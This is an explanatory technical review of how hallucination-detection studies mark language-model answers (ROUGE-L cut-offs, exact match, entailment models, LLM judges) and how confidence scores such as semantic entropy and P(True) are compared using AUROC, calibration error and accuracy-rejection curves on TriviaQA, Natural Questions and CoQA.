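The question in the second row was whether some characters were nice to the other critters, so "mean" implies "no", but the rule only counts shared words and these answers have none. The rule errs in the last two rows because a wrong name or date can still share words with the right one.

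The formula also limits the length of a good answer. An answer that contains the whole reference passes a cut-off of *t* only if *a* is less than *r*(2 − *t*)/*t*. At a cut-off of 0.3, the answer must have fewer than 5.7 times as many words as the reference, so if the reference is one word, the answer can have at most five. At 0.5, it can have at most two. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would correctly reject "September 8, 2018" but would also reject "He turned 80". No cut-off avoids both kinds of error, because the answer naming the wrong queen scores more than twice as high as the one giving the correct age.

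Kuhn and colleagues checked their rule by marking 200 answers by hand. The rule's marks matched theirs on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. The rule suits short answers, and OPT's TriviaQA answers were short because the prompt contained ten solved questions with short answers. The CoQA figure is less impressive than it looks, because OPT got about 82% of those questions right according to the rule. Marking every answer right would therefore probably have matched the hand marks about four times in five.

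### Different papers, different rules

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for marking answers in five 2024 papers proposing ways to detect hallucinations. Qiu and Miikkulainen accepted answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. Yin and colleagues required at least 0.5 in their main experiments and tried 0.3 as a check. Duan and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Chen and colleagues reported results for ROUGE-L above 0.5 and, separately, for an embedding similarity above 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the expected one.

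An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to mark answers. In Kuhn and colleagues' comparison, raising the ROUGE-L score needed for an answer to count as correct from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered OPT's accuracy by 5 percentage points on TriviaQA and nearly 6 on CoQA.

A marking rule that works for one model can also fail badly for another. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the internal states of five models and used a ROUGE-1 cut-off of 0.3 to label answers right or wrong. The rule marked more than 95% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's Natural Questions answers as wrong, and the researchers left that combination of model and dataset out of their analysis.

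They give two reasons for the high error rates in their experiments. The models were small and had no access to outside information, and Google queries differ from the text that language models typically learn from. Neither reason explains well why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher error rate on Natural Questions than the original Llama-7B, which had 77% of its answers marked wrong. On TriviaQA, the newer model did much better than the older one, with 26% marked wrong against 43%. It would be odd for the newer model to know more quiz facts but so many fewer of the facts that people search for.

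A more likely explanation is that the newer model, which was trained to follow instructions, answered the search queries in full sentences. A correct sentence of six or more words fails this rule if the answer key is a single word. The same rule accepted 74% of the model's TriviaQA answers, so long answers can be the main cause only if the model wrote longer answers to search queries than to quiz questions. Reading a few dozen of the rejected answers would show whether it did.

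Suresh and colleagues support their rule by citing earlier work that found 96% agreement with human labels. This matches Kuhn and colleagues' result for TriviaQA, which came from a different model with ten examples in its prompt. That result is little evidence of how accurately the rule marks a chat model's answers to Natural Questions.

### What people accept and exact match rejects

The most direct way to measure a marking rule's errors is to have people mark the same answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), using 301 questions from NQ-open and 12 models, which gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair and could search the web for evidence. They did not know which model had produced an answer or whether it was in the answer key. They disagreed on 202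 pairs (13.6%), and a third person decided those.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the models under different markers. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answered from memory, while EMDR² and DPR searched Wikipedia first. BEM is a small model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent.

| Model | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
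| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

With no examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked last under exact match, far behind systems that it equalled or beat under human marking. Adding 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-marked score by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from learning the expected format. The 64-example version had the highest human-marked score of the 12 models, but its lead of 2.7 points over EMDR² is too small to mean much with 301 questions.

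Kamalloo and colleagues then examined the 493 answers that people had judged correct but exact match had marked wrong. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". ROUGE-L would score that answer 0.22 and mark it wrong too. Another 20.6% were responses to questions with several possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference answer, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. For example, one question asked for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and its reference answer was the K'iche' when the right answer is mestizos.

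The *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* paper reports a similar exercise with more levels of correctness. The competition used new questions collected in the same way as Natural Questions. Three people rated each answer as "definitely correct" (right under the usual reading of the question), "possibly correct" (right under some reading) or "definitely incorrect". An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two of the three gave it that rating.

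| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

In the competition's separate contest for systems smaller than 500 megabytes, UCLNLP-FB won under exact match, but NAVER RDR won when people marked the answers.

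Using a lenient human standard instead of a strict one mattered about as much as using human judges instead of exact match. FB Hybrid's score rose 13.5 points when people replaced exact match, and another 12.5 points when "possibly correct" answers also counted. Most of this second gain came from ambiguous questions. On the 51.5% of questions that the organisers classed as unambiguous, the two human standards differed by only 2.9 points.

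Raters don't always agree on the strict standard either. Any two raters agreed on whether an answer was definitely correct 85.7% of the time, so a marking rule that agreed with one rater 86% of the time would do about as well as another rater. All three raters found the question of who has the most Super Bowl rings ambiguous, and they gave three different ratings to "Pittsburgh Steelers". Two of the three rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches had more rings than he did.

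### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. Researchers give it the reference answer and the question-answering model's answer, usually with the question, and accept that answer if the probability is high enough. This method can match "not required in all jurisdictions" with "typically, no", although they share no words.

Whether an answer is marked right can depend on the direction of the implication check. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine". If the reference has to imply the answer, the answer fails because the reference doesn't mention the river. If the answer has to imply the reference, it passes, but so does "Paris, founded in 1887", which contains a false date. Checking in both directions, as Kuhn and colleagues did to group sampled answers by meaning, would reject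 both answers.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, a reference answer, the answer to be marked and marking instructions. Lin and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo two marked examples and counted an answer as correct if the model rated its consistency with the reference above 70 out of 100. In a sample they checked by hand, the judge's marks matched theirs on 98.0% of answers for TriviaQA, 95.9% for Natural Questions and 90.9% for CoQA, or about 95% overall.

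These results are encouraging but imprecise. With 99 answers per dataset, the true agreement on CoQA could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. In the earlier check, ROUGE-L agreed with people on 96% of TriviaQA answers and 89% of CoQA answers, so the judge's advantage over this simpler rule looks small. But the two checks are not directly comparable, because Lin's sample included answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model whose longer sentences would probably have made ROUGE-L agree with people less often.

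One of the examples Lin and colleagues use to show that the judge is better is doubtful. The question asks when the last bear was killed in the United Kingdom, and the reference answer is "c. 1000 AD". The judge accepted an answer that said it happened over a thousand years ago, in the 9th century. The 9th century ended about a hundred years before the reference date, so a strict marker could reasonably reject the answer.

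A model acting as judge can also ignore the reference answer. One question in Natural Questions is when it became law to stand for the national anthem, and the reference answer is 22 June 1942. gpt-3.5-turbo answered that no US federal law requires people to stand, and when it judged this answer, it gave a score of 100 out of 100. Lin and colleagues think it relied on information from its training. The answer may well be factually right, because the 1942 flag code is a guide to etiquette with no penalty for sitting. But marking this way is risky, because a model that has learned something false will accept the same falsehood in an answer.

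Kamalloo and colleagues found this weakness on a larger scale. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any evidence. When three systems were used to judge these 47 answers, InstructGPT accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT prompted without examples was the only one of the 12 models that the InstructGPT judge marked more generously than people did. This could be because the judge had learned the same false information, or because it tends to accept long, detailed answers. GPT-4's lower figure suggests that stronger judges are less likely to accept unsupported claims.

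Even the human judgments in such comparisons are open to dispute. Kamalloo and colleagues' main example of a plausible but false answer is "Jack Nicholson", in reply to the question of who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. They count it as wrong because he won in 1976, but that year's ceremony honoured films from 1975, so many people would accept the answer.

### Agreement with the key and agreement with the facts

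Valjakka and colleagues argue that many disagreements about marking come from mixing up two standards. Under faithfulness to the key, an answer fails if it makes any claim that the key does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the key or contains a specific false claim, such as a wrong date. A correct answer that adds a true detail not supported by the key therefore fails under the first standard and passes under the second. The table applies both standards to the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the key.

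| Answer | Faithful to the key | Factually correct | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | No | No | Yes, with a false detail |
| Lyon | No | No | No |
| I am not sure | Yes, as it makes no claim | Yes, as it makes no claim | No |

The researchers tested which standard of correctness automatic markers follow in practice, using about 100 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and TruthfulQA's invite answers based on common misconceptions. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered all 300 questions. One person labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness and could look up claims that the answer key did not settle. A second person independently labelled 300 of them.

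The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two people agreed on 271 of the 300 answers (90.3%). They would have agreed on about half by chance, so their kappa was 0.81. Kappa is stricter than the raw percentages that Kuhn's and Lin's groups reported, because a marker can't score well merely by accepting every answer on an easy dataset.

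The next table shows how well the automatic markers agreed with the first human marker. Each range covers the three answering models. Under the "strict" prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. Under the "factual" prompt, a detail missing from the reference does not count as a contradiction, and correct additions are acceptable.

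| Marker | Kappa, strict prompt | Kappa, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-off | 0.40 to 0.48 | Uses no prompt |
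| Entailment model, cut-off 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.05 | Uses no prompt |

#### Why the strict prompt did so badly

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the human labeller had accepted. It was among the best judges with the factual prompt, so it did not lack the ability to judge well. It followed the strict instructions literally and rejected nearly every answer that added anything to a short key. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instructions more loosely and scored well with both prompts.

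The factual prompt was also longer and included a step-by-step procedure, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt for GPT-5-mini. Switching to the factual standard raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 in the short version and from 0.31 to 0.74 in the structured one. Adding structure to the factual prompt raised kappa by only 0.025. The short factual prompt includes one sentence telling the judge that missing information is not a hallucination if it is true.

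In another test, they deleted the extra material from a set of answers and marked them again with the strict prompt. The share of acceptable answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions had caused more than half of those errors.

The entailment model had the same problem more severely. It checked whether the reference implied the answer, and rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the labeller had accepted across the three answering models. Choosing the best cut-off for each answering model raised the entailment model's kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40, still no better than ROUGE-L.

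#### ROUGE-L with its best cut-off

The ROUGE-L results overstate how well the rule agrees with the human labels, because the researchers used those labels to choose the cut-off for each answering model. When they chose the cut-offs using two-thirds of the answers and tested them on the rest, kappa fell slightly, to between 0.35 and 0.47.

The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. At 0.07, an answer of up to 27 words passes if it contains a one-word reference answer. The rule then does little more than check whether the two share a word, so it accepted many bad answers, and these made up most of its errors. A cut-off of 0.3 would have rejected many good sentences. If the 0.3 rule is copied from a test of short answers to a test of full sentences, it will probably agree with people much less.

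#### Answer length

Long answers are harder to mark. With the factual prompt, the three best judges (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) disagreed with the human labeller on 4% to 5% of answers of at most 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more claims, and one false detail is enough to change its label.

This favors TriviaQA, where most answers are short. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.81 for Llama's TriviaQA answers, 0.82 for Gemma's and 0.60 for Mistral's. The two people had a kappa of 0.80 on TriviaQA. The first two results are as good as one could reasonably expect, though each is based on only 100 answers.

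#### Limits of the study

The study seems to support its main lesson well, that a judge's instructions must specify how to treat true information added to an answer. The study's numbers are harder to apply to earlier work.

The strict prompt is harsher than the ones in some published tests. Lin and colleagues asked about "consistency". Farquhar and colleagues asked whether two answers meant the same thing, and a judge given that question might well accept "Paris, which lies on the Seine". Valjakka and colleagues class both the word-overlap rules and Farquhar's prompt as faithfulness standards, but they did not test that prompt on their 900 answers. The gap between the strict and factual prompts is therefore not an estimate of the errors in published labels.

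The factual prompt also closely follows the human labellers' instructions, so some improvement was bound to result. If the labellers had judged answers by their faithfulness to the answer key, the strict prompt might have done better than the factual one.

The labels record hallucinations rather than failures to answer, so "I am not sure" counts as acceptable, as does a vague reply with no specific false claim. Someone testing whether a confidence score predicts correct answers would normally count both as wrong or exclude them. With the factual prompt unchanged, a model that always declined to answer would have no labelled errors. This difference in purpose must also cause some of the disagreements between ROUGE-L and the labeller, because a refusal that shares no words with the answer key fails any cut-off above zero.

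The sample is also limited. It contains no answers from Natural Questions or CoQA, and all three answering models are small. The length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, including 192 of the 297 from TruthfulQA. The main comparison relies on one person's labels, and nobody recorded how often that person had to look beyond the answer key.

### When a simple rule is good enough

Exact match and ROUGE-L take very little compute, whereas Lin and colleagues had to send their judge a separate request for every answer. They left out the answers, about 0.7% of the total, for which the judge's first reply contained no usable number.

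Simple rules such as exact match also give the same verdict every time, provided that everyone uses the same answer key and cleans up the text in the same way. The provider of a commercial model used as a judge can update or withdraw it, and the model's verdicts can vary between runs. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's kappa for the same Llama answers was 0.756 in one run and 0.811 in another, both with the same factual prompt.

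Exact match rejects many correct answers, but it accepts a wrong one only if the answer key is faulty. An exact-match score is therefore usually a lower limit on a model's accuracy, whereas ROUGE-L and LLM judges can overstate or understate it.

For very short answers, the simple rules can be accurate enough. Kuhn and colleagues report 96% agreement on TriviaQA, close to the 98.0% for Lin's judge. Researchers can encourage short answers by putting solved examples in the prompt, but exact match remains inaccurate on NQ-open. Even with 64 examples, InstructGPT scored 33.9% under exact match and 75.8% when people marked its answers. NQ-open's answer keys list few alternative wordings, while TriviaQA's include aliases from Wikipedia.

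Answer keys that accept more wordings can also help. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven models on 444 questions from a 2002 competition, where the keys are regular expressions, patterns that match several ways of writing an answer. Marking with these patterns ranked the models in the same order as human marking did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Writing patterns for every question takes work, and none of the three datasets includes them.

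Chat models that answer in sentences need an LLM judge or human markers. The judge's instructions should specify how to treat true additions, false details and refusals, and researchers should check a sample of its verdicts by hand for each dataset and each answering model. A single overall check could miss large differences. When Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge with the factual prompt, its kappa was 0.82 for Gemma's answers on TriviaQA but 0.48 for Mistral's on TruthfulQA.

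## How confidence scores are tested against the marks

After a marking rule has labelled every answer right or wrong, researchers use a statistic to summarise how well the confidence scores predict those labels. The most common are AUROC, expected calibration error and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The same confidence scores can do well on one statistic and badly on another.

### AUROC

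Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and its three wrong answers have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Matching every wrong answer with every right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in eight of them, all except the pair where the wrong answer scores 0.4 and the right one scores 0.6. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

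Kuhn and colleagues describe AUROC as the probability that a right answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a wrong one. This definition is backwards and would give the six answers an AUROC of 1/9, or 0.11. Their reported results follow the usual direction, in which a higher AUROC is better.

The full name is "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers choose a cut-off and flag every answer whose uncertainty is above it. A cut-off of 0.5 flags two of the three wrong answers here and one of the three right ones. They plot the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs in the right order.

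AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores would leave it at 0.89, so it cannot show whether an uncertainty of 0.4 corresponds to any particular risk of error. It also doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. With ten copies of each right answer, accuracy would rise from 50% to 91%, but AUROC would not change. This makes AUROC useful for comparing datasets of different difficulty, but a user can't work out from AUROC alone how many errors will remain after discarding the doubtful answers.

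### The accuracy-rejection curve

The accuracy-rejection curve answers that practical question. Researchers discard the most uncertain answers step by step and record the accuracy of the rest. For the same six answers, the steps are:

| Answers kept | Right answers among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

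The area under the curve is the average of these accuracies, 75%. Discarding answers at random would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 81%.

The area penalizes confident errors more heavily than AUROC does. For example, two other rankings of three right and three wrong answers both have an AUROC of 7/9, but the area is 67% when the wrong answers are the second, fifth and sixth most confident, and 71% when they are the third, fourth and sixth. A drawback is that the average gives equal weight to every level of rejection, including impractical ones where the user discards almost every answer. The curve is also noisy at those levels because so few answers remain.

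A larger drawback is that the area depends on the model's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right. With a perfect ranking, accuracy is 100% until the user keeps more than a share *a* of the answers. After that, keeping a share *x* gives an accuracy of *a*/*x*. For a large set of answers, the area under this curve is

*a* − *a* ln *a*.

A useless confidence score has an area of about *a*, the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has an area of about 0.90 even with a useless score, while a model that is right 10% of the time reaches only 0.33 with a perfect one. Comparing raw areas across datasets mostly shows which dataset was easier.

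One remedy is to report the share of the possible gain that a confidence score achieves. This is the score's area minus the area for random rejection, divided by the gap between the areas for perfect and random rejection. The prediction rejection ratio, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues used to study ambiguity, follows the same principle.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error measures whether confidence values match how often answers are right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

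ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose that 60 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while 40 answers have a confidence of 0.55 and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Lower is better.

Wang and Zhang found that a confidence score can have a low calibration error and still rank answers poorly. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 95.6% of the time when it reasoned and then stated a confidence. Its calibration error was only 0.01, but its AUROC was a mediocre 0.68. When Wang and Zhang instead asked for two candidate answers with a confidence for each, and combined five samples, AUROC rose to 0.82. Calibration error also rose, to 0.17, because disagreement among the samples pulled confidence well below the model's accuracy.

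*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes two scores that rank answers almost equally well but differ in calibration. One counts the distinct meanings among a model's sampled answers, and the other measures their number on a continuous scale. In one test, their respective AUROCs were 0.846 and 0.844, while their calibration errors were 0.35 and 0.13.

Many uncertainty scores, such as a count of meanings or an entropy, can exceed 1 and are therefore not probabilities. Researchers have to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1 before measuring calibration, so the result partly depends on the conversion. Kuhn and colleagues avoided calibration measures for a related reason. A language model assigns a probability to each string of words, and finding its probability for an answer's meaning would require adding up the probabilities of every possible wording.

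### Scores that need no training

The confidence scores in this section mainly use token probabilities, the model's own judgement of its answer, agreement among sampled answers, or semantic entropy, which can combine agreement with probabilities. None of them requires a separate program trained on right and wrong answers.

#### Token probability

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and an eight-token answer 0.43. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Perplexity, a common uncertainty score, is the exponential of minus this average.

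In Kuhn and colleagues' test, correcting for answer length made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short. The correction has no strong theoretical justification, because a longer answer may really be more uncertain.

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris but split it between "Paris is France's capital" and "The capital of France is Paris", which lowers the probability of each sentence.

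#### Asking the model

In the P(True) method, the model first samples several answers. Researchers then list these answers in a new prompt, propose one of them and ask the model whether it is true. The score is the probability the model gives to replying "True". Some papers use the probability of "False" instead and call the score P(False). Researchers usually add solved examples to the prompt, so the method may need a few labelled answers.

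In a simpler version, the model states its confidence as a number. This works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, but the number may reflect a habit of sounding confident. In a more elaborate version, called verbalized probability distribution, the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, so it can give one answer a high probability only by giving the others low ones. For the capital of France, it might give 0.62 for Paris, 0.18 for London, 0.05 for Berlin and 0.15 for "none of the above".

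#### Agreement among samples

Agreement scores compare the answers a model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. The simplest is the average word overlap between answers, calculated with ROUGE-L. Others use an entailment model to group the answers by meaning and then count the groups.

Lin and colleagues argue that a whole-number count is too crude. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another, and these answers are neither the same nor completely different. They therefore measured the similarity of every pair of answers and computed a continuous count from the results (using the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian). The count was slightly above 2 for ten answers about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

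Another of their scores rates each answer by its average similarity to all the sampled answers, including itself. Suppose similarity is 1 between answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If nine out of ten samples mean "Paris" and one means "London", each Paris answer scores 0.9 and the London answer scores 0.1.

#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely probability is spread over meanings instead of strings. In the French capital example, merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" left two meanings, Paris with probability 0.9 and London with 0.1, and lowered the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

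Nobody knows the probability of every possible meaning, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages −ln *p* over the distinct meanings with equal weights. In the Paris example this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely "London" counts as much as "Paris". A later version of the method, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), weights each meaning by its estimated probability, which gives 0.33.

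They also introduced a discrete version that needs no token probabilities because it uses the share of samples with each meaning. Nine Paris answers and one London answer again give an entropy of 0.33. This estimate is rough with only ten samples. If Paris had a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that London never appeared, and the estimated entropy would then be zero.

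Semantic entropy also depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's decisions by hand and found it accurate 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues show one failure on a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

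### Kuhn and colleagues' results on TriviaQA and CoQA

Semantic entropy beat entropy over strings, word overlap and P(True) on both datasets when tested with ten samples per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, and its lead over P(True) was large.

The number of different meanings helps to explain why its AUROC was lower on CoQA than on TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Average meanings, right answers | Average meanings, wrong answers | AUROC of the count alone | AUROC of semantic entropy |
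|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, counting the distinct meanings among the model's samples worked nearly as well as semantic entropy, because the samples varied much more when the model was wrong. On CoQA, the samples varied little whether the model was right or wrong. The wrongly answered CoQA questions averaged 1.77 meanings each. Every question has at least one, so at least 23% of them must have had exactly one. All ten samples agreed on those questions, so counting meanings could not flag the error. Some of these answers may have been good ones that the ROUGE-L rule rejected.

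The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the samples are. A low temperature makes the samples too similar to reveal uncertainty, while a high one adds errors that the model would not otherwise make. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy worked best at 0.5. Earlier work had tested ordinary entropy at 1.0, which Kuhn and colleagues argue made it look worse than it was.

### Lin and colleagues' results on all three datasets

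Lin and colleagues tested OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and gpt-3.5-turbo with 20 samples per question. The table shows their results for LLaMA 2 as percentages for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The figures in parentheses, calculated from their results, show the share of the possible gain over random rejection.

| Basis for discarding answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
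| Random choice | 76.2% (0) | 44.1% (0) | 78.7% (0) |
| P(True) | 82.5% (31%) | 44.3% (0.4%) | 79.9% (7%) |
| Number of meanings | 91.4% (75%) | 57.6% (40%) | 83.7% (27%) |
| Word overlap | 91.7% (76%) | 61.9% (53%) | 89.3% (58%) |
| Continuous count of meanings | 93.1% (83%) | 63.6% (58%) | 90.2% (63%) |
| Semantic entropy | 94.0% (88%) | 62.4% (55%) | 89.3% (58%) |
| Best possible ranking | 96.5% (100%) | 77.6% (100%) | 96.9% (100%) |

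The continuous count of meanings achieved 83% of the possible gain on TriviaQA, against 63% on CoQA and 58% on Natural Questions. By raw area, it did about as well on CoQA (90.2%) as on TriviaQA (93.1%) and far worse on Natural Questions (63.6%), but the area on Natural Questions was low mainly because LLaMA 2 answered most of the questions wrong.

How much a confidence score can improve on random rejection depends on the model as well as the dataset. The gap between random and perfect rejection was 29 percentage points for OPT on TriviaQA but 15 on Natural Questions, where it had few right answers to rank highly. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the gap was 12 points on TriviaQA, where it made few errors, and 28 on Natural Questions. The gap equals −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, so it is largest when the model is right about 37% of the time.

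Word overlap did surprisingly well for such a simple method. For LLaMA 2 on CoQA, it tied with semantic entropy, possibly because answers that stay close to a passage tend to repeat its wording. P(True) was close to useless on two datasets. For OPT it was worse than random on all three, so the model's scores for its own answers were slightly misleading.

Twenty samples may be more than most users need. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, even three gave a large improvement over random rejection.

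### Farquhar and colleagues' test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the claim about what semantic entropy detects to "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in one sample and the incorrect G12D in another. The term excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned something false.

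They tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on TriviaQA, NQ-open and three other datasets, with 400 test questions from each and no supporting texts. The models answered in full sentences and GPT-4 marked the answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
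| Entropy over strings, corrected for length | 0.691 |

The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the standard one. This matters because the discrete version doesn't need token probabilities, which users of commercial models often can't see. Full-sentence answers may favour methods that group answers by meaning, because the same fact can be worded in many more ways in a sentence than in a short phrase.

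Farquhar and colleagues consider the AUROC of 0.790 a lower limit on how well their method detects confabulations, because the answers marked wrong also include consistent errors, which the method was not designed to catch. That seems plausible, but the test cannot confirm it, since the datasets only label answers right or wrong. A user who wants to avoid false answers also needs a warning about consistent errors.

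### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In later comparisons, token probability is consistently a weak score, but the best score varies. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, tested two LLaMA 2 models and a Mistral model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and two other datasets. They compared both versions of semantic entropy with two scores that measure how widely a model's internal states differ across samples. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the AUROCs of these four scores were within 0.013 of each other for the same model and dataset. Across models and datasets, they ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, while length-corrected entropy over strings ranged from 0.65 to 0.69.

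This suggests that once a method compares samples by meaning, refining the formula further adds little. Lin and colleagues had similarly found that how similarity was measured mattered more than how the similarities were combined into a score.

#### Asking works better with newer models

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) compares perplexity, P(False) and SINdex, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and scores how well they agree. The table gives the AUROC of each on TriviaQA, then on Natural Questions.

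| Model | Perplexity | Agreement (SINdex) | Asking the model, P(False) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.80 |

For the two older models, measuring agreement between answers worked better than asking the model whether its answer was true (P(True)), but P(True) worked better for both Qwen3 models. The difference was large on TriviaQA and small on Natural Questions. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become competitive for very capable models.

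The advantage does not hold for every kind of question. For Qwen3-14B on SQuAD, a dataset of questions written about Wikipedia passages, asking had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 for agreement.

Perplexity was barely better than chance on TriviaQA for three of the four models. All three are chat models or belong to a newer family than Llama 2. The exception, Gemma-2-2B, appears to be a base model without chat training. Chat training may make token probabilities less informative, but four models are too few to show this.

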